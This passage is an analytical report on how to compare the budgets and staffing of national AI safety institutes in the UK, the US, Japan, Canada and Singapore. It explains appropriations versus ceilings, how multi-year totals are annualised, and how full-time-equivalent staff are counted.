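Statisticians have long faced the same problem with research spending in general. The standard guide countries use to measure research and development comparably is the *Frascati Manual* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which distinguishes funder-based from performer-based reporting. In the first, those who provide the money report how much they set aside for research, while in the second, the organisations that do the research report how much they spent on it, wherever the money came from.

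The two methods treat the same sums differently:

| Item | Funder's figure | Performer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Money the institute spends on its own tests | Included | Included |
| Grant from the institute to a university | Included | Counted by the university |
| Money the institute receives from another department | Counted by the other department | Included |
| Planned money that nobody spent | Included | Left out |

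The manual recommends calculating a country's total research spending from the reports of performers, the bodies that do the research, rather than funders. Performers know what they spent and when, while a funder may know only what it intended to provide. Using performers' reports also avoids counting a grant twice, once for the body that gives it and once for the body that receives it.

DSIT used both methods. The tables with the institute's £66 million are funder-based, since they show what the department planned to provide. Its annual report also uses a performer-based measure, the country's gross spending on research and development, which was 2.64% of GDP in 2023. That measure is published about two years late and combines business spending for the calendar year, government spending for the financial year and university spending for the academic year.

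For AI safety institutes, the performer's figure is more useful. People compare budgets mainly to judge how much testing and research each institute can do, which depends on what it spends on its own work. The performer's figure also suits a network such as INESIA. For the British institute, it would exclude the Challenge Fund grants and include any money from other departments.

The manual's method is more useful here than its definition of research, which excludes routine testing because such work produces no new knowledge. A standard set of checks that an institute repeats on every new model might not meet that definition, even though such checks are a large part of why governments created the institutes. A comparison should therefore use the manual's rule about whom to ask, but count all of an institute's testing, whether or not it qualifies as research.

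Most of the figures currently available come from funders. A comparison based on them is acceptable if every institute in it has a funder's figure and the compiler says what each figure covers. Anyone able to write to the institutes could get better figures by asking each one how much it spent on its own work in its last full financial year, including pay and rented computing but excluding grants to others. A second question should ask how much shared offices and services cost, or whether the first answer already includes them.

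## Telling requests, authorisations, appropriations and spending apart

An American fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. For fiscal 2026, the US centre's budget was $10 million, $11 million or $15 million, depending on the source. For later years, the published figures range from $20 million to $100 million.

Most of these figures come from NIST, through either Szakal's budget slides or NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Federal Budget IQ, a service that follows federal budgets, quotes Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026 in *FY26 Appropriations*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants a larger centre, has estimated how much funding the centre has and how much it needs. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill that would establish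 the centre in law.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Stage | What the money is for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $82.7 million | Budget request | All of NIST's AI work | NIST |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | Planned allocation | AI work at NIST, with no mention of the centre | Szakal |
| 2026 | $1,847.1 million | Appropriation | All of NIST | Szakal |
| 2026 | At least $55 million | Appropriation | All of NIST's AI work | Federal Budget IQ |
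| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation, as a ceiling | The centre | Federal Budget IQ |
| 2026 | $11.0 million | Starting point for the 2027 request | The centre | Szakal |
| 2026 | $15 million | Appropriation plus half of a loan | The centre | Institute for Progress |
| 2027 | $73.0 million | Budget request | All of NIST's AI work | NIST |
| 2027 | $27 million | Budget request | The centre | Institute for Progress |
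| 2027 | $28.0 million | Budget request | The centre | Szakal |
| 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation proposed in a House bill | The centre | Roll Call |
| 2027–2032 | $100 million a year | Withdrawn amendment to that bill | The centre | Roll Call |
| Any | $84 million a year | Outside estimate of need | The centre | Institute for Progress |

None of the rows is an outturn.

### Three sums for 2026, one inside another

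Congress passed the fiscal 2026 spending law in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year, and gave NIST about $1.85 billion. It also issued an explanatory statement directing agencies how to divide their money. Federal Budget IQ reported that the statement set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI work, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre.

The $1.85 billion overstates NIST's own resources. Szakal shows that $663.2 million of it was for earmarks, which are outside projects chosen by members of Congress. Without them, NIST had $1,183.9 million, about 2% more than the year before, and its research funding fell by $13.25 million. The total including earmarks rose by 60%, so a writer could use the same table to report either generous funding or a cut.

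The $55 million pays for two parts of NIST, which divides its AI work between the centre and the Information Technology Laboratory, one of its research laboratories (NIST, 2026). The Institute for Progress observes that much of the centre's current work overlaps with the laboratory's AI work. Some of the other $45 million may therefore pay for testing much like the centre's own. A comparison of all government AI testing could fairly include that part of the money, but a comparison of institutes should leave it out.

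### What "up to" permits

A $10 million ceiling lets NIST give the centre any amount up to that level but guarantees no minimum. NIST sets the actual amount later, in a spend plan. According to Szakal, writing in June 2025, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review the plan after the president has signed the law, and then Congress approves it.

That can take most of the year. Szakal's slides from March 2026 listed the fiscal 2026 plan as under review by the executive branch. The mid-June slides had the same entry, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left, although they may have repeated the old wording. Anyone who quoted $10 million as the centre's budget that spring was probably quoting the upper limit on an amount the government had not yet decided.

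The same June slides list the centre's existing funding as $11.0 million, $1 million above the ceiling. The Institute for Progress uses both numbers, $10 million for the appropriation and $11 million for the base of the next request, without explaining the difference. NIST's figure for all its AI work in 2026, $56.0 million, is also $1 million above the minimum Congress set, so the same extra million may explain both gaps. NIST may have had some room to exceed the ceiling, because directions in an explanatory statement generally do not bind an agency unless the law makes them binding.

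Congress set a limit of "up to" $10 million for the centre, but by April 2026 some accounts had dropped the words "up to". In a letter to House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote that Congress had provided $55 million for NIST's AI work, "with $10 million allocated to" the centre, and cited a news article in a footnote. The Associated Press story from November also called the $10 million an allocation. NIST may have allocated the full amount by now, but if it gave the centre less, the gap with the UK institute is wider than the story's ratio of one-eighth.

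### Whether a loan counts as budget

The Institute for Progress also signed that letter, but it estimates the centre's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million. It adds the full $10 million that Congress allowed to half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. The Institute counts only half the loan because it was for both fiscal 2025 and 2026.

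The fund lent the money before the centre took its present form, and for the narrower purpose of evaluating what AI models can do and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely. The Institute explains this in a note and includes the loan because the work matches the centre's current tasks.

The $15 million figure is better for comparing how much work each institute could do in 2026, because borrowed money also pays for tests. A comparison of what legislatures provided must exclude the loan. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, written for members of Congress, counts only new appropriations for each year. If NIST repays the loan out of later appropriations, a multi-year total that includes both the loan and those appropriations counts the same dollars twice.

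The equal split between the two years is an approximation. NIST recorded a transfer of $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 "for IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, the agency that houses the fund. If that was the first part of the loan, $5.7 million remained for 2026, and the centre's total would be $15.7 million. NIST does not mention the fund or the centre in that entry, so the transfer may be unrelated.

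The Institute calls the $15 million the centre's "current operational budget", but that figure is out of date because the loan period ended in September 2026. Unless Congress or NIST adds money, the centre's funding will fall back to about $10 million in fiscal 2027 without a vote to cut it.

### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for money to expand the centre. The Institute for Progress puts the request at $27 million, which is the $11 million base plus $16 million for rapid testing of new systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Szakal's June slides put it at $28.0 million.

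The difference seems to come from an adjustment for inflation. NIST's submission builds up the request for all its AI work in these steps:

| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | 56.000 |
| Adjustment for inflation | +0.947 |
| Programme increase | +16.053 |
| Request for 2027 | 73.000 |

The better figure for the centre is $27 million, which is its $11.0 million plus the programme increase. In Szakal's slides, the centre's funding grows by $17.0 million, which equals the programme increase plus the inflation adjustment. But the inflation adjustment is for all of NIST's AI work, most of which is outside the centre.

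AI was the only area in which the administration sought a programme increase for NIST. It asked to more than double the size of the centre, but in the same submission it proposed cutting the agency's total from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, mainly by dropping the earmarks and ending federal support for a manufacturing programme. The change in the agency's total therefore gives the wrong impression of what the administration wanted for the centre.

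### An authorisation and a withdrawn amendment

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. Like any authorisation, the bill would provide no money itself, though a headline could easily present either figure as the centre's new budget.

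According to Roll Call, Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the level to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but put off the question.

Budget amounts do not always shrink from one stage to the next, although they mostly did in the invented country's example. Obernolte's bill would authorise $7 million a year less than the administration had already requested. The centre has also received money since fiscal 2024 without an authorisation of its own.

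The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would bring back the initials CAISI.

### Where the 2027 appropriation stands

In early December 2026 the centre still had no full-year appropriation for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. It had been running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies at existing levels. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House approved the Senate's version on 1 September, with funding until 11 December.

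A second temporary spending law is the most likely next step. Trapnell reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) that Congress had not completed the annual spending bills by the end of November. One member of the Senate Appropriations Committee expected an extension into February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested 31 March.

At a rate of $10 million a year, the centre gets about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. An extension to 31 March would bring that to about $5 million. If Congress then granted the full $27 million, the centre would have the last six months of the year to spend the other $22 million, and would probably not manage to spend it all.

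Both chambers' appropriations committees have published proposals. The House version would give NIST $1,299.8 million, according to Szakal, or $1,025.2 million without earmarks. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill text on 12 November. A summary by the committee's Republican majority, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, puts NIST's share at $1.1 billion. It does not specify whether that includes earmarks, so it is unclear which chamber would give NIST more for its own work.

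The Senate summary has no separate figure for the centre. One may appear in the NIST passages of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* or of the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), because Congress set the 2026 ceiling in a document of this kind. Any such figure would be one committee's proposal until the two chambers agreed on a final bill. For now, a comparison should use the fiscal 2026 figure and give the year.

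### An estimate of need

The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out every relevant task in the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. This figure is part of an outside group's case for more money, so it does not belong in a table of budgets.

The Institute sorted the tasks into four groups, estimated the staff for each and applied a standard cost per post:

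| Part of the estimate | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | Up to about 32 |

The total depends on how much of the plan the government wants carried out. The Institute acknowledges that agencies have no legal duty to follow the plan's recommendations. It estimates that a smaller centre, which would run basic evaluations and leave out many of the secondary tasks, would cost $26 million. The administration's request of $27 million would pay for roughly that version. The Institute objects that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it describes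 as much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

The Institute also describes $84 million as on a par with peer organisations, but this is partly because it compared its estimates with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. The figure is therefore not independent support for the British level of spending.

### What became of the $82.7 million request

NIST requested $82.7 million for its whole AI programme in fiscal 2025, including $47.7 million in new money, which Congress never provided. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution that kept NIST's research funding at $857.2 million, the same as in 2024. Szakal's slides from June 2025 set out a plan to put $10.0 million of that existing money into AI.

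The $10.0 million is about an eighth of the $82.7 million that NIST requested for its AI work, but the two figures probably do not cover the same things. The request included a base of $35 million for work already under way, while the $10.0 million looks like an amount that NIST moved within its research budget on top of such work. The slide lists research, testing methods and technical standards as its uses and does not mention the centre. The amount matches the centre's ceiling in fiscal 2024 and 2026, but the slide does not establish that it was the centre's budget for 2025.

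### One centre counted as two

*NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) shows how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can be mistakenly credited with NIST's whole AI budget. The article, on a website about grants, divides the $55 million into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for AI research, "including the AI Safety Institute's work" on testing models. Because the centre and the institute are the same body, both amounts can seem to belong to it.

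Almeida's article therefore gives the centre $10 million under its new name and an unstated part of the other $45 million under its old name. The $45 million is in fact for NIST's AI work outside the centre. A reader who knows that both names refer to one body and adds the amounts gets $55 million, more than five times the ceiling Congress set.

The article is also wrong about how far NIST's $1.85 billion exceeds the administration's proposal. Almeida puts the difference at 21%, but Szakal gives the proposal as $831.9 million, which makes the difference about 122%, or 42% without earmarks.

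### The missing outturn

There appears to be no public record of what the centre has spent in any year. American budget documents include two measures that come close to an outturn. Obligations are the commitments an agency makes during the year, such as signing a contract, and outlays are the cash it pays out. NIST's 2027 submission gives actual obligations for fiscal 2025, but its summary table combines AI with quantum science and biotechnology. The three areas together had an appropriation of $154.1 million and obligations of $138.6 million, or 90% of the appropriation. As with the digital line in DSIT's accounts, the category is too broad to show what one institute spent.

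NIST-wide figures give reasons to doubt that the centre spent exactly what Congress allowed. NIST ended fiscal 2025 with $81.0 million of uncommitted research money, up from $51.2 million a year earlier. About 420 employees had left by May 2025, according to Szakal, which would have reduced its wage bill.

Unspent money can also raise spending in the following year. For fiscal 2026, NIST planned to commit $223.3 million to AI, quantum science and biotechnology, although Congress had appropriated $203.4 million for them. Spending can therefore fall below the appropriation in one year and exceed it in the next.

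Even an exact match between two figures can mislead. NIST obligated $843.9 million from its research account in fiscal 2025, and the 2026 appropriation for that account, excluding earmarks, was also $843.9 million. The match is a coincidence, but someone who found the number in both places could think that both referred to the same budget.

Some of the centre's money might never appear in an appropriation under its name. The Institute for Progress suggests several ways to pay for a larger centre without waiting for Congress, including shifting NIST's existing research money, drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses and charging other agencies for evaluations. A figure for the centre's actual spending would include money from all of these sources.

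If NIST follows its usual practice, its budget submission for fiscal 2028 will contain actual figures for fiscal 2026. Those will help only if NIST lists the centre separately. Otherwise someone will have to ask NIST, if necessary through a freedom of information request, how much the centre obligated in each fiscal year and where the money came from.

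## Turning multi-year totals into annual figures

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the UK institute but did not say in its press release what period the money covers. The new money would raise the institute's planned annual budget from £60 million to £180 million if it covers one year, but only to £90 million if it is spread evenly over four.

### Why totals lose their periods

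Governments often set research budgets several years at a time so that institutes can hire staff and sign long contracts. In *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), CaSE, a British group that campaigns for science funding, welcomed the department's four-year plans because they make it easier to plan ahead. Ministers also have a political reason to prefer totals, because £240 million looks more impressive in a headline than £60 million a year.

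Comparing totals that cover different periods can also hide a large change in annual funding. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) reported that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British research funder, would get at least £1 billion over four years, up from a first budget of £800 million over five. The total rose by 25%, but the yearly average rose by 56%, from £160 million to £250 million.

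Journalists often leave out the number of years a sum covers when they shorten an announcement to a list. The £120 million was part of a package for AI that also included £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported that the £23 million was for three years, but *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Dunya News, 2026), a Reuters story, gave the sum without the period.

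The ten sums in the Reuters list add up to £621 million, close to the £600 million in the story's opening line. That total therefore combines a three-year sum with nine others whose periods the story does not give, so nobody can turn it into an annual figure.

### The method

Four steps turn a total into a figure that a reader can compare:

1. Find the first and last financial years that the money covers.
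2. Look for a yearly profile, which is a published plan showing the amount for each year.
3. If there is no profile, divide the total evenly by the number of years.
4. Label the result as an average, and give the total and the years beside it.

The years in a multi-year total are easy to miscount. The period from 2026–27 to 2029–30 covers four financial years, although subtracting 2026 from 2029 gives three. "Until 2030" is even less clear, because it could mean the end of March 2030, when the British financial year ends, or the end of December 2030.

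A yearly profile is better than an average because public bodies rarely spend the same amount every year. DSIT's research plans from October 2025 show how far the two can differ. All amounts are in millions of pounds:

| Body | Total, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Average year | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | 1,220 | 305 | 220 | 400 |
| Met Office | 1,467 | 367 | 327 | 456 |
| Office for Life Sciences | 925 | 231 | 146 | 286 |
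| UK institute | 240 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

ARIA's budget rises from £220 million in the first year to £400 million in the last, so the average overstates the first year by 39%. The Met Office has a supercomputer payment due in 2027–28. The Office for Life Sciences spends heavily at first on recruiting volunteers for a large health study, and its average is 58% above its planned spending in the last year. Of these four bodies, only the UK institute has a flat budget, so dividing its £240 million evenly gives the correct figure for each year.

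A new institute's spending is more likely to follow ARIA's pattern, because the institute starts with few staff and grows. Dividing its total evenly across the years will usually overstate spending in the first year and understate it in the last.

### The £100 million of 2023

In April 2023, ministers announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, but did not say what period it covered. In April 2025, DSIT published a separate allocation of £66 million for the institute for 2025–26, which it called "continued investment". If this allocation began when the earlier money ended, the £100 million covered at most the two financial years from April 2023 to March 2025.

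The £66 million budget for 2025–26 is also strong evidence against spreading the £100 million to 2030. That would have given the institute about £14 million a year, so its budget would have grown almost fivefold in 2025–26. DSIT would hardly have described such an increase as continued investment.

The announced £100 million averages £50 million a year over two years, the same as the annual budget that CSIS reported from unnamed sources. But the taskforce had to recruit its staff from scratch, so spending was probably lower in 2023–24 and higher in 2024–25. A split of £30 million and £70 million would fit the announcement as well as an even split.

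Whether ministers have kept the 2023 promise to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding for the rest of the decade depends on the split. If that level was £50 million, the £60 million planned for each year from 2026–27 is more than the promise required. If it was £70 million, the plan falls £10 million a year short. The average can't show which is right, because using it means assuming the 2024–25 figure.

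It is also unclear how much of the £100 million the taskforce and the institute spent, since some of the money may have gone to AI in public services. Unless DSIT's accounts for 2023–24 and 2024–25 are more detailed than those for 2025–26, finding out would require a freedom of information request for spending in those two years, with the taskforce's other projects listed separately.

Until then, £50 million a year is a reasonable estimate, provided the writer calls it an average over an assumed two years.

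### The £240 million of 2025

The government announced its next large sum for the institute in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reported that DSIT would get £2 billion to carry out the government's AI plan, including £240 million for the institute. The report gave no yearly figures for the institute and did not mention its existing budget.

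The report did mention a three-year period, but for a different sum, £1.2 billion for digital projects. A reader who divided the institute's total by three would get £80 million a year, 21% more than the £66 million the institute had in 2025–26.

The correct period was four years, because research counts as capital and the Spending Review set capital budgets for four years, compared with three for day-to-day budgets. A reader who knew this could have worked out in June that the annual figure was £60 million. DSIT did not publish the annual figures until 30 October, in a table showing £60 million for each year from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

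The £240 million over four years averages £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025–26. That is a cut of £6 million a year, or £24 million in total. If prices also rise by 2% a year, the £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025–26.

The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed the institute's £240 million as part of the boost, with no hint of a cut. "Boost" was accurate for DSIT's research budget as a whole, which was due to grow faster than prices, but not for the institute's budget. Readers could discover the cut only by looking up the £66 million.

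The total in the October table is also easy to misread. The table has five yearly columns, starting with 2025–26, but the £240 million total covers only the last four, an average of £60 million a year. Dividing by five gives £48 million, which would make a small cut look like a large one.

### The £120 million of 2026

Four days before the October Budget, HM Treasury promised "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute" in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It linked the money to testing, research and the development of technical standards, but did not say which years it would cover.

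Here is what the institute's annual budget would be under each of the four most obvious periods, if the government adds the money to the £60 million already planned and divides it evenly:

| Period | Extra per year | Annual total | Evidence for this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million | None |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million | None |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | Indirect |
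| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | Indirect, but weaker |

Three years is the best guess for the period the funding covers. The institute's published plan ends in March 2030, which left three full financial years after the one in progress when the Treasury made its announcement. Stan also reported a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute in the same package. Four years seems less likely, although it would match the whole of the existing plan, because more than half of 2026–27 had already passed, leaving little time to spend a full year's share.

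Spending all the money in a single year would triple the institute's budget, which would then fall back to £60 million. That would be hard to manage if the money were for researchers' salaries, but a large purchase of computing power could use it up.

The £120 million could also be a yearly sum that continues indefinitely. This is unlikely, because HM Treasury wrote "£10 million per year" in the same press release for a smaller item, research on how AI will change jobs. It would probably have written "per year" after the larger sum too if that were annual.

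None of this confirms how many years the total covers. The document to check is HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the full report laid before Parliament on 28 October, which has a chapter on policy decisions and an annex on government spending. The Cabinet Office, which has hosted the institute since July, may also publish a yearly plan. A writer who can't find the number of years in either should give the range of £90 million to £180 million, name £100 million as the most likely figure and explain why.

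Even if the funding period is confirmed, it might not last, because the government plans another spending review in 2027 that could change both the £60 million base and the new money.

Press coverage did not clarify the period the money covered, and one report also left out the word "additional". In *Budget 2026*, an article in the newspaper City AM, Koopman (2026) wrote that the package included "£120m for the AI Security Institute". Someone who read only that line could mistake £120 million for the institute's whole budget. A reader could also count the same £120 million twice, because the article appeared on the day of the Budget, four days after the press release.

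Koopman's list includes several other items that someone compiling budgets might mistakenly add to the institute's funding, such as £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £165 million for protection against biological threats. Both concern AI safety in a broad sense, but the government announced them separately from the institute's money.

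### Whether "additional" money is new

Funding is new if it raises the institute's budget above what the government had already planned for the same years. Once the government publishes its next yearly plan, readers can check this by subtracting the old plan's figures for those years from the new ones.

For the three years from 2027–28, the old plan gives the institute £180 million. The results below are invented, but they show how the test would work if the £120 million is for those years:

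| Next published plan | Three-year total | New money |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million a year | £300 million | £120 million |
| £80 million a year | £240 million | £60 million |
| £60 million a year | £180 million | None |

In the middle case, half of the announced sum would replace money the government had taken out of the plan. In the last case, the £120 million would be part of the £180 million DSIT had published a year earlier.

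The subtraction is valid only if the old and new plans cover the same work. It would not be valid if the Cabinet Office published one combined figure for the institute and its other AI teams.

The size of the increase also depends on the base year. A budget of £100 million a year would be 67% higher than in 2026–27, but 52% higher than in 2025–26, when the institute had £66 million. The second figure is lower because part of the new money would only reverse the cut between those two years.

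There is some reason to expect that the money is new, because the Treasury described funding as "additional" for the institute and an existing investment fund, but not for the new bodies in the package. However, a promise of more money is weaker evidence than a plan that shows the increase.

Putting the British announcements on one timeline shows how little their size reveals about the institute's budget in any year:

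| Financial year | Annual figure | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £50 million | Average of the £100 million over an assumed two years |
| 2024–25 | £50 million | Same average |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | Published allocation |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | Published plan |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £100 million | Published £60 million plus the £120 million over an assumed three years |

The largest headline sum, £240 million, coincided with a cut in the annual figure. The £120 million is half that size but would produce the biggest increase in the series if all of it is new money. Only the figures for 2025–26 and 2026–27 rest entirely on published yearly amounts, so a chart should mark the others as estimates.

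### Canada and Singapore

Canada's C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, which is probably too high for the first year because the country's financial year starts in April and the government did not launch its institute until November 2024. If the institute spent C$4 million in the remaining months, it would have C$46 million for the next four years, or C$11.5 million a year. Canadian budgets normally show the cost of each new measure year by year, so the 2024 federal budget is the official document to check before using the average.

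The S$50 million grant from 2022 for Singapore's Digital Trust Centre averages S$10 million a year over five years. The five-year period is an assumption, and over four years the average would be S$12.5 million.

Even if five years is right, about two of them had passed when the centre became Singapore's AI safety institute. If the centre spent the money evenly, roughly S$30 million was left by then, and some of that may have continued to support its research on digital trust.

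"S$10 million a year" omits the grant's age and original purpose, though it looks more precise than "S$50 million from 2022". A table that uses the annual figure should label it as an average for the Digital Trust Centre over an assumed five years. Only the government bodies that made the grant or Nanyang Technological University, which hosts the centre and could report its AI safety spending since May 2024, could provide a better figure.

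## Counting staff who are seconded, part-time or shared

The US centre had about 60 staff in March 2026, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Yet the centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 29 people at the full cost per post that the Institute for Progress uses. Both figures may be right, because an institute does not have to pay everyone who works for it.

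Staff numbers are a common check on budgets. Salaries are a large cost for an institute that runs its own tests, so the number of people it employs gives a rough minimum for its spending. Outsiders can also count staff more easily than spending, because institutes that publish no accounts still describe their teams to attract recruits. Staff numbers also need no currency conversion.

Staff figures have problems similar to those of budget figures. A government can approve posts that nobody fills, just as it can approve money that nobody spends. The count also depends on who is defined as staff.

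### Forty names, 26 full-time equivalents

Suppose an institute lists 40 staff. The table shows how much working time they provide over a year, how much of that time goes to technical work, and how much of it the institute pays for.

| Group | Names | FTE | Technical FTE | FTE the institute pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical employees | 11 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Full-time policy and operations employees | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
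| Half-time researchers | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Full-time technical secondees, paid by their own employers | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Managers lent by the ministry for one day a week | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical contractors hired for three months | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Research fellows paid by a charity, two days a week | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Unpaid advisers, half a day a week | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
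| Recruits who start next year | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 26.0 | 20.1 | 19.5 |

The institute has 40 staff by headcount but 26 full-time equivalents. Excluding managers, advisers, and policy and operations staff leaves about 20. There is no standard definition of technical staff, so another institute might include a research manager whom this one leaves out.

The number of approved posts could be higher than any of these. Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces a British minister's answer about another government AI team, which had agreed funding for 70 full-time staff but had filled only 43 posts. Counting all 70 would have overstated the team's size by more than 60%.

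The 40 staff names do not include university researchers funded by the institute's grants. Those grants come out of its budget, so a comparison of budget with headcount should either count these researchers or subtract the grants.

The best count depends on the comparison. The 26 FTEs show how much work the institute can do, whoever pays for it, but cost per employee should be based on the 19.5 FTEs on its own budget. If its budget for pay and running costs is 8 million, dividing by the 40 names gives 200,000 each, while dividing by 19.5 gives about 410,000 per FTE.

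### The UK institute: 30, 100 or 200

The Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of the UK's AI Security Institute, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The institute claimed "over 30 technical staff" on its own website, probably in 2024, and "over 100 technical staff" on its home page by March 2026.

In June the institute's "About" page still listed the larger number, next to funding of £66 million per financial year. That was the budget for 2025–26, not the new financial year. If nobody had updated the funding figure, the staff number may have been out of date too.

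Both claims leave out the policy, operations and strategy teams, which the institute lists separately. The best published total is the Japan AI Safety Institute's figure of about 200 in March 2026, but it has no stated source or method. In May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, put the institute at "roughly 100 employees". This may be the number of technical staff rather than of all employees.

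The figure of 200 could come from an older official count. In February 2024 a minister said the "AI Policy Directorate and AI Safety Institute" had roughly 200 officials between them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Those officials included teams working on regulation and international relations. If the Japanese figure comes from that answer, it includes people who never worked for the institute.

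At typical staffing ratios, support staff would not account for the difference between a total of 200 and the website's "over 100" technical staff. The Institute for Progress assumes one support post for every six to ten technical staff, which it describes as in line with the UK institute. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would need 10 to 17 support staff. Reaching 200 would then require more than 80 people in policy and strategy, or many more technical staff than "over 100" suggests.

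A cautious description of the UK institute would be "over 100 technical staff and perhaps 200 people in all". The choice of count affects comparisons with the US centre, which has 60 staff. The UK institute is 1.7 times as large by its technical count and 3.3 times as large by its total.

DSIT (2026) publishes monthly workforce data with separate columns for headcount and full-time equivalents (FTEs), but only for whole organisations. The institute was a directorate inside one, so the data don't show it separately. Ministers sometimes give figures for smaller units. In Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), DSIT reported 32.9 FTEs for a single team. A member of Parliament could ask the Cabinet Office, which now hosts the institute, for an equivalent FTE figure.

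Even an exact count would require deciding how to count people with two jobs. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She is one name on the staff list but may count as less than one full-time equivalent.

### Part-time staff and secondees in Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute's recruitment guide, *AISIで一緒に未来をつくりませんか* (2025), gives a more useful count of 35 staff, of whom 20 are full-time. The fact sheet with these numbers is dated 26 December 2026, evidently a misprint, since the guide came out on 26 December 2025.

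A staff figure of about 23 has also circulated for the institute. This is below the institute's own recent totals but close to its number of full-time staff, so it may be an earlier count or one that excludes most part-timers.

At least two of the institute's leaders hold other posts. Its director, Akiko Murakami, was still an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan in July 2026 and also held a post at its parent company, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). One deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, also runs a digital centre at IPA, the public agency that houses the institute's office. Another, Suguru Nishimura, works only for the institute.

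The number of other staff with a second job is not public, but the recruitment guide explains how such arrangements work:

- Full-time secondees form the core of the staff and go back to their own company for one day a month to report.
- Part-time secondees with specialist skills can work at the institute for two or three days a week.
- Individual experts receive an hourly wage.
- Members of working groups volunteer without pay.

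If all 15 of the staff at Japan's institute who are not full-time worked two or three days a week, they would amount to 6 to 9 FTEs. The institute would then have 26 to 29 FTEs instead of 35. The true number could be lower, because experts paid by the hour may work much less than two days a week.

IPA pays each lending company a salary for its secondee, set by IPA's own pay scale, so the public bears at least part of the cost. The company presumably covers the difference if it pays its employee more. The institute pays its volunteers no wages, yet more than 30 organisations take part in one of its working groups. A staff count that excludes secondees and volunteers misses some of the institute's work, but including them would make the institute look several times its real size.

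Counting planned staff can also cause errors. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported a draft plan to "immediately" increase the institute's staff from roughly 30 to about double that. The Cabinet approved the plan on 23 December 2025, but in March 2026 the institute still had about 30 full- and part-time staff. It blamed a shortage of AI specialists and limits on the terms it can offer as a public body. A table that used the planned figure of about 60 would put Japan level with the US centre.

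### The best count for the US centre

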